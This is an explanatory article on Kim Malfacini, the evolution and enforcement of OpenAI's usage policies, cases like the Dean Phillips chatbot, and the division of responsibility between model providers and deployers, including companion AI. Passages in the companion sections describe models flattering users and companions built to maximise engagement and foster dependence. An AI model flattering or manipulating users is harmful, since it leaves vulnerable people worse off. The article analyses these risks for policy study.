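# Kim Malfacini on AI usage policies and the accountability of model deployers

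## Malfacini's role and how OpenAI writes its usage policies

Kim Malfacini is a product policy specialist who has worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and before that at Meta. Product policy specialists decide what people may do with a company's products, write the rules and get users to follow them. OpenAI calls its rules usage policies, and they apply both to people who use ChatGPT and to businesses that build products on OpenAI's models.

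The fullest public account of Malfacini's career is *Kim Malfacini*, a profile on The Org, a website of company organisation charts. It lists two posts at Meta, governance manager and product policy manager, in which Malfacini drew on input from academics, civil society groups, activists and users to improve the company's policies. Malfacini earlier worked in public policy at the solar company Sunrun, on legislative and regulatory campaigns. The most recent post listed is in product policy at OpenAI, alongside a master's course in AI ethics and society at the University of Cambridge that Malfacini began in 2022. The profile is undated, so it doesn't establish whether Malfacini still works at OpenAI.

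Malfacini's known public work consists of one journal article and some statements to the press. *The impacts of companion AI on human relationships* (2025) is about chatbots designed for friendship, romance or emotional support. The press statements, made for OpenAI in August 2023, were about its rule on political campaigning. Malfacini does not appear to have published anything or given a public talk on usage policies in general. OpenAI issues its policies in the company's name, so outsiders cannot tell which rules, if any, Malfacini drafted.

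According to OpenAI's job advertisement *Product Policy, Cyber Policy Manager*, the product policy team develops, implements, enforces and communicates the rules for the company's services, so the people who write a rule also help apply it. Cybersecurity rules are hard to write because OpenAI wants security professionals to use its tools for defence and wants to keep attackers from using them, yet both may type the same request, such as asking for the weak point in a server. The rule therefore has to depend on something outside the request. OpenAI's current wording prohibits breaching "another's system or property", so the rule depends on ownership and permission, which a model can't always determine from a chat.

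### A shop, its chatbot and OpenAI

Suppose a shop that sells garden tools wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about deliveries and returns. It pays OpenAI to use a model rather than training its own, and its software sends each question to that model through an API, an interface that OpenAI provides. OpenAI is the model provider because it developed the model and gives others access to it. The shop is the deployer because it builds a product on another company's model and offers it to users. The customer who asks the chatbot a question is the end user. A usage policy, or acceptable use policy, is a provider's set of rules on what anyone may use its models for. The provider's terms make these rules binding.

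OpenAI's contracts use different terms for the same distinctions. In the *Service terms* (2026), the shop is the "Customer" and the people who use its chatbot are its "End Users".

A contract binds the garden shop to OpenAI's usage policies. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), since replaced, were an agreement between OpenAI and the business customer, who accepted both the terms and the usage policies by signing up. People using ChatGPT for themselves came under separate terms of use. Someone who only chats with the shop's assistant agrees to neither document. OpenAI can warn the shop or close its account, but it has no comparable power over the shopper, so it has to rely on the shop to deal with the shopper's conduct. Much of the argument about deployers' accountability starts from this gap in OpenAI's control.

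### From approval in advance to monitoring

OpenAI now leaves deployers to work out whether their products comply, but at first it judged the products one at a time. The changelog at the end of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) goes back to February 2021, when the document was called "Use case guidelines" and the company clarified that it would not permit generators of tweets or Instagram posts. Two weeks later it added detailed requirements to apply case by case. The decision depended on the type of product, so a tweet generator was prohibited even if its tweets were harmless.

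In November 2021 OpenAI renamed the document "Usage guidelines" and added a section on content to its existing rules on types of application. Both sets of rules applied for over a year, so a deployer had to check that OpenAI accepted its type of application and that the application's output followed the content rules. OpenAI reorganised the application rules twice in 2022, first as "App Review" in March and then in June as a set of application categories, each with its own requirements.

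OpenAI then ended prior approval in two steps, about two weeks apart. On 25 October 2022 it told developers that they no longer had to wait for an answer after submitting an application, as long as they complied with the policies. On 9 November, three weeks before ChatGPT came out, it dropped registration and said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring.

OpenAI gave no reason in the changelog, though scale is an obvious candidate. Reviewing applications takes staff time for every applicant, including the great majority who want something as ordinary as a returns chatbot. Monitoring takes far less staff time per deployer, but it can catch a harmful product only after people have started using it, and only if the monitors notice. The change also made the shop responsible for a judgement OpenAI used to make. Since November 2022 the shop has had to read the rules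 and decide for itself whether its chatbot is acceptable, and it loses its access if it decides wrongly.

In February 2023, OpenAI merged its use-case rules and content rules into one document, which made them easier to read. *Usage policies* (2023) covered all users of the company's models, tools and services, and gave more specific guidance for industries that OpenAI considered high risk. Under these policies, OpenAI might first ask a deployer to change its product, and could suspend or close the account for repeated or serious violations.

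Since then OpenAI has gone back and forth on how far to tailor the rules. A revision in January 2024 added guidance for particular services. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force from 29 October of that year, instead gives a single set of rules for every product. A single set is easier to find and cite, but rules that must cover both a teenager doing homework and a lender assessing loans tend to be general. Specific rules are most useful to deployers, who need to know what to build.

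The policies had meanwhile taken on more weight. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out how it monitors its models for dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had decided to handle the risk of manipulation and deception through its terms of service, including limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and by watching for violations after release. These measures are weaker than withholding a model, at least against a determined abuser, because terms of service restrain only people who obey them or whom the company catches.

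### The rules in force since 20 November 2026

OpenAI announced the current version on 21 October 2026, a month before it took effect. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules or as the incorporation of principles the company had already published. The first six prohibitions, which cover threats and harassment, self-harm, sexual violence, terrorism, weapons, and illicit goods, have the same wording as in October 2025.

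Many of OpenAI's prohibitions are absolute, including those on using its services for real-money gambling, academic dishonesty, fraud, malicious hacking or bypassing its safeguards. The rules on children are the most detailed of these. OpenAI bans child sexual abuse material, whether or not AI generated any of it, and reports apparent cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. It also bans conduct towards minors that falls short of abuse, such as promoting unhealthy diets, shaming their appearance, encouraging dangerous challenges and engaging them in violent role-play.

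The garden shop will have little trouble with any of that. Deployers with more ambitious products have to look more closely at the uses that OpenAI permits only under certain conditions, because they must design part of the product to meet those conditions.

| Use | Condition |
|---|---|
| Tools that give others tailored advice of a kind that requires a licence | Appropriate involvement of a licensed professional |
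| Automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas | Human review |
| Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | A medical or safety need |
| Building facial recognition databases | Consent of the people in them |
| National security, law enforcement or intelligence work | OpenAI's review and approval |
| Giving third parties direct access to OpenAI's models | OpenAI's prior review and approval |

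The second row covers high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas. OpenAI names twelve such areas, including credit, housing, employment, insurance, medicine and migration, and counts a step as high-stakes if it materially affects a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. A chatbot that reports where a parcel is makes no such decisions. If the shop starts selling ride-on mowers by instalments and lets the chatbot turn applicants down, the chatbot is making credit decisions, and a person has to review them. OpenAI does not define human review in the policy. An employee who reads each application and can overturn the result plainly meets the requirement. Going by the wording alone, an employee who clicks "confirm" on two hundred refusals an hour arguably meets it too, and a deployer who wants to keep costs down has an incentive to read it that way.

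The rule on licensed advice is unusual in that OpenAI addresses it to deployers, people "building or offering AI tools" for others. A customer who cuts a hand on a faulty hedge trimmer and asks ChatGPT about suing is not a deployer. If the shop's own chatbot told that customer whether the claim would succeed, the shop would need to involve a lawyer. The shop would also break the rules if it let the chatbot claim to be a lawyer.

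A longer passage bars customers from using OpenAI's models or their outputs to produce training data, labels, scores or other training signals for models meant as alternatives to, or substitutes for, OpenAI's own, unless their agreements expressly permit it. OpenAI justifies this on safety grounds, saying that a model trained on another's outputs can pick up its capabilities without its safeguards. The risk is real, but the rule fits it badly, because whether a model counts as a substitute depends on what it competes with, not how dangerous it is. As drafted, the rule protects OpenAI's market at least as well as it protects the public. It would seem to ban the shop from training a small, harmless model on saved chats to stop paying for the API, while a risky model for a purpose that OpenAI doesn't serve might escape this particular rule.

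The last two rows of the table describe a return, for a few customers, to the advance approval that OpenAI gave up in 2022. The company may grant exceptions for security and police work case by case, after reviewing the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. Each exception covers only that partner and use, on the agreed conditions. Approved customers must still preserve human judgement over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, and observe OpenAI's prohibitions concerning mass domestic surveillance.

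The approval rule for intermediaries covers businesses that let third parties reach OpenAI's models directly. OpenAI presumably wants to vet these businesses first because it may never deal with the deployers they serve. The garden shop is exempt because OpenAI does not ask for approval merely because an application uses its models to power a feature. OpenAI therefore reviews businesses in advance where the stakes are highest or where it can see the least of how its models are used, and monitors everyone else.

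A user who thinks OpenAI has enforced a rule by mistake can appeal, and the company promises to "work to make things right". The policy sets no deadline and provides for no outside reviewer. OpenAI also reserves the right to withhold access wherever it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. A deployer can therefore follow every listed rule and still lose access to the model its product runs on.

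### Other developers' lists

In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Kevin Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products, and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Their number and type varied widely among developers. The count is now out of date, as OpenAI alone has revised its policy several times since, but the variety matters to any deployer that uses more than one provider. If the shop sends its English customers to one company's model and its French customers to another's, it must follow both policies, and a feature that one provider allows may get its account with the other closed.

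Klyman treats these policies as a form of self-regulation and compares them to older examples, such as the rules of public libraries that lend out 3D printers but forbid users to print untraceable guns. Both work in much the same way, by naming specific prohibited uses and reserving the power to punish violations. A developer can do this by limiting a user's queries or closing the account. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* notes that developers also often filter their training data to remove what their policies prohibit, as OpenAI did with erotic content for GPT-4. Where this filtering works, the deployer gets a model less able to produce the prohibited content, and the provider has fewer violations to police.

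Two of Klyman's criticisms closely fit OpenAI's current text: developers use these policies to keep competitors away from their models, which is the problem with the training rule, and strict enforcement can shut out researchers. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" alongside malicious hacking and the circumvention of safeguards. It has a fair reason, because an honest tester's probe looks just like an attack. But outsiders who want to check whether OpenAI's safeguards work now need an invitation from OpenAI.

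### Private rules on speech

Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, who researches freedom of expression, objects more broadly that usage policies privately govern what people can say with AI's help. He argues that developers should hold these policies to the tests that human rights law applies to governments. Under those tests, a restriction should be clear enough for people to know what it covers, serve a legitimate aim, and go no further than that aim requires.

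The reply that OpenAI is not a government is more convincing for a shop that uses its model than for the shop's customers. OpenAI does not jail people, and a company may decide what its own product writes. The shop also chose OpenAI and can switch to a competitor. Its customers encounter the rules through the shop's product and may not know that they exist.

OpenAI currently bans the use of its services for "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation". The aim is legitimate, since human rights law allows limits on speech to protect other people's reputations. But the rule is unclear, because OpenAI doesn't define defamation in the policy and the law differs from country to country. In England, a newspaper that relies on the truth of a damaging statement has to prove it. In the United States, a politician who sues has to prove that the statement is false and that the publisher knew it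 was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A reporter using an OpenAI model to draft an article on a minister's finances can't tell from the rule which of these standards applies, or whether OpenAI has its own.

Proportionality depends on how OpenAI responds to a breach, and on this point the policy's wording has, if anything, got worse. In the 2023 version, OpenAI spoke of asking for changes first and reserved suspension for repeated or serious violations. In the current version, it warns only that users who violate the policy may lose access or face other penalties. Moderators may well still escalate step by step, but the policy doesn't promise that they will.

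OpenAI's rule on likenesses is narrower than its rule on defamation. It bans using a person's likeness without consent only where the result could confuse people about what is authentic, which leaves room for an obvious caricature. OpenAI could add a similar limit to the defamation rule in a few words, for instance by restricting it to false statements of fact. Without one, a news site that builds a writing assistant on the API has a reason to block more than the rule requires. If the assistant refuses to criticise anyone by name, a few reporters will be annoyed, but if it produces something the rule prohibits, the site could lose access to the model.

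## How usage policies are enforced: the case of political campaigning

Malfacini's statements to the press concerned OpenAI's March 2023 ban on using its models for political campaigning and lobbying, which made an exception for "grassroots advocacy campaigns". According to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*, the ban covered producing campaign materials in high volumes, aiming them at particular demographic groups, and building chatbots to spread campaign information. This rule is harder to enforce than most because a violation depends on who is writing, to whom and how often, and OpenAI mostly sees only the text.

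### What OpenAI can see at each step

OpenAI can first apply a rule when its model answers a request. It trains its models to refuse some requests, and Semafor counted this ability to build safeguards into the chatbot itself as an advantage over social media platforms. The model has only the conversation to use in deciding whether to refuse. That is enough if someone asks for a leaflet and names both the candidate and the intended voters. But a conversation rarely shows whether the person works for a campaign or is a student writing an essay, and it never shows that many other accounts have asked for the same leaflet. The model may have even less information in a deployer's product, because it receives only what the deployer's software sends.

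Automated checks come next. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, which sort text into categories, along with blocklists, reasoning models and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files. Hash-matching works well on an abusive photograph that has circulated for years, but it is little use against campaign messages because a model can word each one differently. OpenAI told Semafor in May 2023 that it was building a classifier to flag requests for large volumes of text that looked related to elections or lobbying. Such a program can count requests, which a model answering a single request can't. A campaign might still avoid being flagged by spreading its requests over several accounts, and a newspaper's requests about an election will look much like a campaign's.

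When violations are rare, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 conversations in a million break the campaigning rule, and a classifier catches 95 of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 10,000 innocent conversations, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. OpenAI could set the classifier to flag only the clearest cases, but it would then miss more violations.

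People therefore have to review the doubtful cases. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is about violence, explains that trained reviewers read flagged material together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems may not fully capture "intent or nuance". A reviewer of political material might notice that one account has requested versions of the same letter for twelve counties. But reviewers only see cases flagged by a classifier or a complaint, and they can't follow the text once the user has pasted it into an email.

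The last step is the penalty. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically warns the ChatGPT user or blocks the answer, and only rarely bans an account, for "egregious behavior". It can also stop a GPT (a version of ChatGPT that one user has configured for others) from being distributed, and the builder can then remove the offending part or appeal. A business that uses the API has more to lose, because closing its account can take down every product that depends on it.

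### The Washington Post's test

In August 2023, five months after OpenAI's March revision, The Washington Post tested the campaigning rule on ChatGPT. It asked ChatGPT to "write a message encouraging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Trump" and got a text about economic growth, jobs and a safe environment for the reader's family. The Post also asked for a case to convince an urban dweller in their 20s to vote for Biden, and ChatGPT listed administration policies that benefited young city voters.

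Both requests clearly broke OpenAI's ban on targeting, as Engadget described it, because each named a candidate and a demographic group in one sentence. The planned classifier would probably still have missed them, because OpenAI was designing it to look for large volumes of text.

Engadget concluded from the results that OpenAI had apparently not enforced the ban over the preceding months. The Post's prompts don't fully establish that. They tested whether the model would refuse, and a reporter's handful of prompts can't show whether OpenAI was acting against accounts that mass-produced campaign material. OpenAI had already acted against one deployer, FiscalNote, that spring.

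Responding to the Post for OpenAI, Malfacini first described the company's past thinking. It "previously had been", Malfacini said, that politics was "an area of heightened risk", and "We as a company simply don't want to wade into those waters." Malfacini offered the second remark as part of that past thinking, though taken alone it sounds like a standing decision to keep out of politics.

Malfacini also said that OpenAI was working on technical measures and did not want them to stop people by accident from making useful material within the rules. Malfacini gave two examples, public health campaigns to prevent disease and small businesses' marketing. According to Engadget, Malfacini conceded that the rules were "nuanced" and would therefore be a challenge to enforce.

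Malfacini's examples are good ones because both call for a persuasive message aimed at a demographic group. A health department may want women in their forties to book a mammogram, and the garden shop may want suburban women in their forties to buy its hedge trimmers. If the Post's prompt had said "book a screening" instead of "vote for Trump", OpenAI would want its model to fulfil it. A filter that blocked persuasion aimed at a group would block both of these messages along with the campaign one.

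Malfacini's concern about blocking content such as disease-prevention leaflets explains why OpenAI was wary of a broad filter, but it does less to justify answering the Post's two prompts. A model could refuse requests for messages urging people to vote for a candidate such as Biden without blocking the content Malfacini wanted to protect.

A narrow refusal also has problems. A daughter who wants help persuading her father to vote for Biden might type much the same words as a party consultant, and so might a teacher who needs an example of campaign rhetoric for a lesson. The consultant could instead leave out the candidate's name, ask for a warm message to suburban women about safe streets and lower taxes, and add the name afterwards. Counting requests doesn't solve this either, because a consultant can ask for one message and send it to 200,000 people with ordinary mailing software, leaving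 OpenAI with a record of a single short chat.

### FiscalNote's press release

FiscalNote, a Washington company that sells policy data and software, owns a platform called VoterVoice. Organisations use it to get their members to write to legislators, and it sent more than 371 million messages to elected officials in 2022. In April 2023 FiscalNote announced SmartCheck, an addition to VoterVoice. As a customer composed a campaign email, SmartCheck would assess its length, its links and any phrases likely to trigger spam filters, and would use ChatGPT to rewrite the subject line. FiscalNote was the deployer, and its customers, which included trade associations and political parties, were the end users.

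FiscalNote exposed the problem in its own press release, where it promised to bring AI to "the multi-billion dollar lobbying and advocacy industry" and to "enhance political participation". OpenAI had banned the use of its models for lobbying a few weeks earlier, and it told FiscalNote not to advertise ChatGPT for politics. Semafor called this the first known case of OpenAI policing how a business advertised the use of its technology.

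FiscalNote kept its product but changed the wording of its release. The revised version (FiscalNote, 2023) removed lobbying from the headline, changed "political participation" to "grassroots participation", and cut the phrase naming trade associations and political parties as customers. An added editor's note limited SmartCheck to grassroots advocacy campaigns and ruled out using it to generate messages to elected or appointed officials. A spokesperson told Semafor that FiscalNote had never intended to violate OpenAI's rules and had deleted the text to "ensure clarity".

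The editor's note was a concession on paper, but FiscalNote didn't explain in the release how it would hold customers to it, and the same release still described VoterVoice as a way to craft messages "targeted at elected officials". The word "grassroots" is also broad. If a trade association uses SmartCheck to polish an email urging 50,000 members to write to their senators, the email arguably counts as grassroots advocacy because it goes to members, but the senators could still get 50,000 letters prompted by a lobby group. FiscalNote could see who its customers were and where their messages went, while OpenAI would have seen little more than requests to rewrite subject lines.

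OpenAI had some reason to worry about AI-written emails to legislators. Semafor cites an experiment in which Cornell University researchers sent more than 30,000 emails, some written by people and some by AI, to over 7,000 state legislators. The legislators were "only slightly less likely" to answer the AI-written ones.

### The Dean Phillips chatbot

OpenAI was much harder on Delphi, an AI start-up, in January 2024. We Deserve Better, a super PAC supporting Dean Phillips, hired Delphi to build Dean.Bot, which talked with the public in an imitation of Phillips's voice. Phillips, a Minnesota congressman, was running against Joe Biden for the Democratic presidential nomination. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on an election as long as it stays independent of the candidate. According to Spectrum News' *OpenAI suspends company over Dean Phillips voice bot* (2024), visitors to the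 site were told that they were talking to an AI tool that might get things wrong.

The disclaimer dealt with deception, but OpenAI banned campaign chatbots whether or not they deceived anyone. In its statement on that year's elections, OpenAI (2024) had also listed "chatbots impersonating candidates" among the abuses it worked to prevent. OpenAI suspended Delphi's account late on Friday 19 January, four days before the New Hampshire primary, but only after The Washington Post had asked the super PAC about OpenAI's prohibitions and published an article pointing them out. Reuters' *OpenAI suspends bot developer for Congressman Dean Phillips* (2024) described the suspension as OpenAI's first action against what the company saw as misuse of its tools in a political campaign.

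OpenAI said that Delphi had been "knowingly violating" its policies on political campaigning and on impersonating people without consent. Delphi apologised and said it had mistakenly believed that OpenAI's terms allowed a political action committee to clone the candidate it supported. The public record doesn't show whether Delphi knew it was breaking the policies. Even if it was a mistake, it is hard to excuse, because OpenAI's ban on campaign chatbots was public and deployers had been responsible since 2022 for checking their own products against the policy.

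The suspension led to the bot's shutdown, but only indirectly. Matt Krisiloff, a founder of the super PAC and former chief of staff to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Post that after its questions he had asked Delphi to replace ChatGPT in the bot with open-source technology. He said the new version was still running when OpenAI suspended Delphi, and Delphi then switched it off. OpenAI's rules covered only the use of its own models, so they did not apply to the new version. Delphi presumably shut it down because it wanted its OpenAI account back for the rest of its business. A developer with no other use for OpenAI's models could have left the bot running.

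Delphi then changed its terms to prohibit any use of its platform by political organisations or individuals. This is stricter than OpenAI's rule, since it would prevent a party from building even an assistant for its own staff. A start-up that has just lost its main supplier has little reason to work out exactly which political uses that supplier allows.

### The campaigning rule in 2026

OpenAI now defines political campaigning mainly by how a message is produced and sent. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* apply the term to generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, whether the advocacy is direct or implied. The company says it limits some campaign uses to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. The restrictions apply to every user, including people with no official role in a campaign.

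| Permitted campaign work | Prohibited campaign work |
|---|---|
| Drafting a speech or script for a person to deliver | Producing campaign emails, texts or robocalls at scale |
| Summarising polls for internal use | Deciding which voters should get which message |
| Brainstorming slogans that someone will deliver | Personalising advertisements or posts |
| Coding and administrative tasks | Running a public chatbot that talks to voters |

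Under this rule, a volunteer may ask ChatGPT for talking points for door-to-door conversations with suburban women in their forties, because a person will speak the words. Emailing the same words to all the women of that age on the voter roll would turn them into segmented campaign messages, which OpenAI prohibits "even if a human reviews them before they are sent".

This rule is more sensible than the one from 2023. It doesn't restrict the daughter and her father, and it focuses on cheap mass persuasion, where AI changes the most. But it is harder to enforce inside ChatGPT, because the volunteer decides how to use the text after the chat ends. OpenAI also doesn't say how many messages count as "scaled", so a candidate for a council seat with 300 voters can't tell whether a single newsletter would break the rule.

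The new test is easier to apply to deployers. Anyone can see a chatbot at a public address, or an advertisement for a product that writes and sends fundraising emails. Dean.Bot would violate the 2026 rule as clearly as it violated the old one. AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as write text, may also let OpenAI see some distribution again, since an agent that logs in to a mailing service to send messages leaves a record.

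A deployer who reads only the main policy could easily get the rule wrong. In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (June 2026), technology policy analyst Tim Bernard pointed out that OpenAI's elections statement restricted only scaled messaging, while its formal policy banned any use for political campaigning. OpenAI reconciles the two by defining "political campaigning" narrowly in a help article, but a business that never finds the article may turn away a campaign that only wants its internal memos tidied up.

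OpenAI avoids some of these judgements with images. In October 2026, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), it began giving a cartoon style to pictures that depict election interference or might discourage people from voting. This makes little difference to a satirist, but someone who wants to fake a photograph of burning ballot boxes gets an obvious drawing, so OpenAI doesn't have to work out which of them is asking. Text has no equivalent, since a persuasive email can't visibly show where it came from in the same way.

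OpenAI relies on investigators to deal with covert propaganda, and they can examine evidence well beyond a chat. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a website of copied and misattributed academic work, an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia, and efforts to hide the operators' Russian origins. OpenAI banned the accounts, although the campaign seems to have reached few people. Investigators can piece together who is behind a message and where it went, as the campaigning rule requires, but it would make no sense to investigate every local candidate's newsletter this way.

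Before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, OpenAI also set up a temporary election "war room". According to Parks (2026) in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races*, its purpose was to keep the company's models from going rogue and to stop people from using them in ways that violated its terms. According to WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026), it was also meant to monitor misinformation and support voters.

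However well OpenAI enforces its policies, a campaign that it turns away can try another company's models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prohibits a similar range of election uses, and Bernard notes that it described its tests in some detail, including whether its models would run a campaign autonomously. Google's elections statement did not set out safeguards against deceptive political content from its Gemini models. Elon Musk's company xAI had no clear elections policy, and its chatbot would reportedly endorse candidates.

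### What outsiders can check

In 2023 Semafor noted that OpenAI, unlike most mainstream social media platforms, did not yet publish regular reports on how often it caught people breaking its rules. OpenAI has since published reports on covert influence operations, starting in February 2024, and its *Trust & transparency* gives half-yearly totals for some other matters. Between January and June 2026, the company made 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material and received 146 government requests for the content of users' data.

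Those totals are unrelated to campaigning. OpenAI's reports to the European Union on ChatGPT accounts it terminates for content that breaks the law or its policies are more relevant. But OpenAI seldom closes accounts and usually warns the user or blocks the answer instead, so a count of closures leaves out most of its enforcement. To judge the campaigning rule, an outsider would need to know how many requests the models refused, what share of the classifier's flags reviewers upheld, and how many deployers received a warning or lost access.

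Refusals are the only part of the process that outsiders can test directly, as the Post did, by typing in a prompt and reading the answer. But a reporter who repeated the Post's experiment on a larger scale today could arguably violate OpenAI's ban on uninvited safety testing.

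## How responsibility is divided between model providers and deployers

A deployer runs the product and deals with its users, so it can see much that neither OpenAI nor an outside tester can. OpenAI relies on this when it leaves the deployer to keep the product within the usage policies. OpenAI itself controls the model and decides what the policies mean.

This arrangement works well enough for the garden shop. If its chatbot insults a customer or invents a refund, the fault is visible in the text, and the customer will probably complain. The arrangement works less well for harm that builds up over months when no single message is at fault. Companion AI, the subject of Malfacini's journal article, can cause this kind of harm.

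### A companion app built on another company's model

Suppose a small company sells an AI companion called Robin. The company wrote the instructions that give Robin its personality, and its software sends those instructions, each user message and some notes on earlier chats to an OpenAI model. One user is a forty-year-old man who has just moved to a new city. At first he tells Robin about his day. Six months later he talks to Robin for three hours a night, consults it before every decision and has stopped returning his sister's calls.

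Robin's maker has probably not broken any of OpenAI's rules. The man is an adult, so the detailed rules on children don't apply, and Robin has neither encouraged self-harm nor posed as a therapist. OpenAI once had a more relevant rule, but it applied to GPTs, and Robin runs on the API. According to *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level* (2024), a report from the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, OpenAI's policies of January 2024 prohibited GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship. Hundreds of "AI girlfriend" bots still appeared in the GPT Store within two days of its launch.

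The two companies also differ in what they can see and change.

| | Robin's maker | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Hours the man spends talking | Sees them directly | Can work them out only if the app labels its requests by user |
| What he said months ago | Has it, if it stores the chats | Has only what it has retained or the app sends again |
| Robin's personality and memory | Writes them | Can read what the app sends but can't edit it |
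| The model's tendency to agree with people | Can counter it with instructions | Can retrain the model |
| Access | Can limit one user's sessions | Can close the company's whole account |

Robin's maker is in the better position in nearly every respect, but it also earns money for as long as the man stays subscribed. OpenAI has less to lose, but its way of intervening is much less precise. Closing the maker's account could remove Robin for every user, including those who were doing fine.

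OpenAI's strongest penalty can itself harm users. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, users described losing a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026, *From Reliance to Overreliance*). Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, list vulnerability to a product's withdrawal among the traits that make companions dangerous. The penalty would therefore harm the most dependent users most. A deadline for redesigning Robin would be far better, though OpenAI's current policy doesn't promise one.

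### Malfacini's article on companion AI

In *The impacts of companion AI on human relationships* (*AI & Society*), Malfacini considers how AI companions may affect users' social skills, motivation to spend time with other people, moral capacities and well-being. The subtitle is "risks, benefits, and design considerations", so the article is about how companions affect people and how to build them better. Any conclusion about contracts between providers and deployers is the reader's inference rather than Malfacini's claim.

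All Tech Is Human's *AI Companions and Chatbots mini guide* lists Malfacini, of OpenAI, among the guests on a 2025 livestream panel. The panel's questions included what responsible design means for companion chatbots and which guidelines govern them.

Most of the later evidence on the four areas concerns well-being. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people reported lower well-being. The researchers read this as support for displacement, the idea that time with a chatbot replaces time with friends and family.

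The effect is small. Other things being equal, a user one standard deviation above average in intensity of use was 0.17 standard deviations below average in time spent with others. The indirect effect of chatbot use on well-being, through human contact, is about 0.02 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues measured human contact only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether the chatbot replaced time with friends or whether people with few friends turned to the chatbot. Either could be true of the man with the Robin app, who had just moved and may have been lonely before he downloaded it.

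In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions, one participant said that talking to her companion made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. Another had become less concerned with finding a human partner. But participants also used companions to keep up with mental health treatment or to get through the time between therapy sessions, and a ban on companions would take away that support.

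Malfacini's point about social skills remains largely a hypothesis. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) cites Malfacini for the suggestion that constant validation may gradually turn users away from human interaction and so make them worse at it. But it also cites studies in which people felt less isolated after using companions, especially people with few friends or social anxiety, and users who said that companions helped them rehearse ways of coping. Both effects could occur in different people, or in the same person at different times.

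The evidence on moral capacities is the thinnest, and it is mixed. The obvious worry is that a companion that never needs anything gives its user no practice in patience or compromise. But Knox and colleagues quote a user of Replika, another companion app, who felt negligent for having created something that depended on their attention and wanted to know what would happen to it if they could no longer talk to it. This user's sense of duty was intact, but it was misdirected at a piece of software.

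Later researchers differ in how cautiously they cite Malfacini. Zhang and colleagues say that companions "could shape expectations about relationships" and make the give and take of human ones seem like hard work. Nguyen and colleagues go further and list the article among work in which researchers have observed people withdrawing from human relationships. The more cautious reading is safer, since even a year-long survey hasn't established the direction of causation. None of these papers disputes Malfacini's argument, but the benefits they report limit how far anyone can take it.

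### Why a company might not build the safer companion

Malfacini also makes design recommendations and acknowledges that companies have a commercial reason not to adopt them. For example, if Robin successfully encouraged the man to ring his sister and join a running club, he might cancel his subscription. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) make a similar but harsher argument about commercial incentives, saying that companion apps exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity.

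Knox and colleagues discuss eighteen potentially harmful traits of AI companions, four of them at length, and trace each one to its likely causes and the harm it might do. One trait is that relationships with AI companions have no natural end. A human friend may move away or marry, but an AI companion like Robin stays available for as long as someone pays for it. The causes they consider include commercial incentives, short design cycles, and training systems to maximise engagement, as the makers of the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce explicitly did.

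They also distinguish between what people want now and what they want to want. Giving a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit satisfies the first desire but works against the second. An app that offers the man another hour with Robin at midnight does much the same if he has been telling himself for weeks that he should get out more.

The authors say that most of these causal links are hypotheses, and they don't aim to abolish companions. Sony AI, where one of them works, describes the aim as giving developers and policymakers a clearer vocabulary for both risks and benefits. Their definition of harm may be the most useful part for dividing responsibility. A companion harms someone who ends up worse off than they would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one. By that definition, Robin's maker may have harmed the man even if he is better off with Robin than with nobody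 to talk to, because it could have built a Robin that didn't keep him in every night.

OpenAI controls some of the causes, and the deployer controls others. OpenAI chooses the training data and decides how readily its model flatters people. The deployer, Robin's maker, decides whether Robin messages its user at eleven at night to say how much it has missed him. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing companions to help people spend time with one another, for instance by letting a companion join a conversation between partners or friends. Only the deployer can build that into the app, but OpenAI could require some such effort as a condition of access, as it already requires human review of credit decisions.

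### Detecting dependence

A condition of that kind does little unless someone can tell when a user is in trouble. That requires looking for patterns across whole conversations, because each of Robin's replies may be kind and sensible on its own. Nguyen and colleagues took this approach. They define emotional overreliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy, and they broke it down into fourteen behaviours that a reader can recognise in a transcript. Five annotators looked for these behaviours in 114 conversations that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated.

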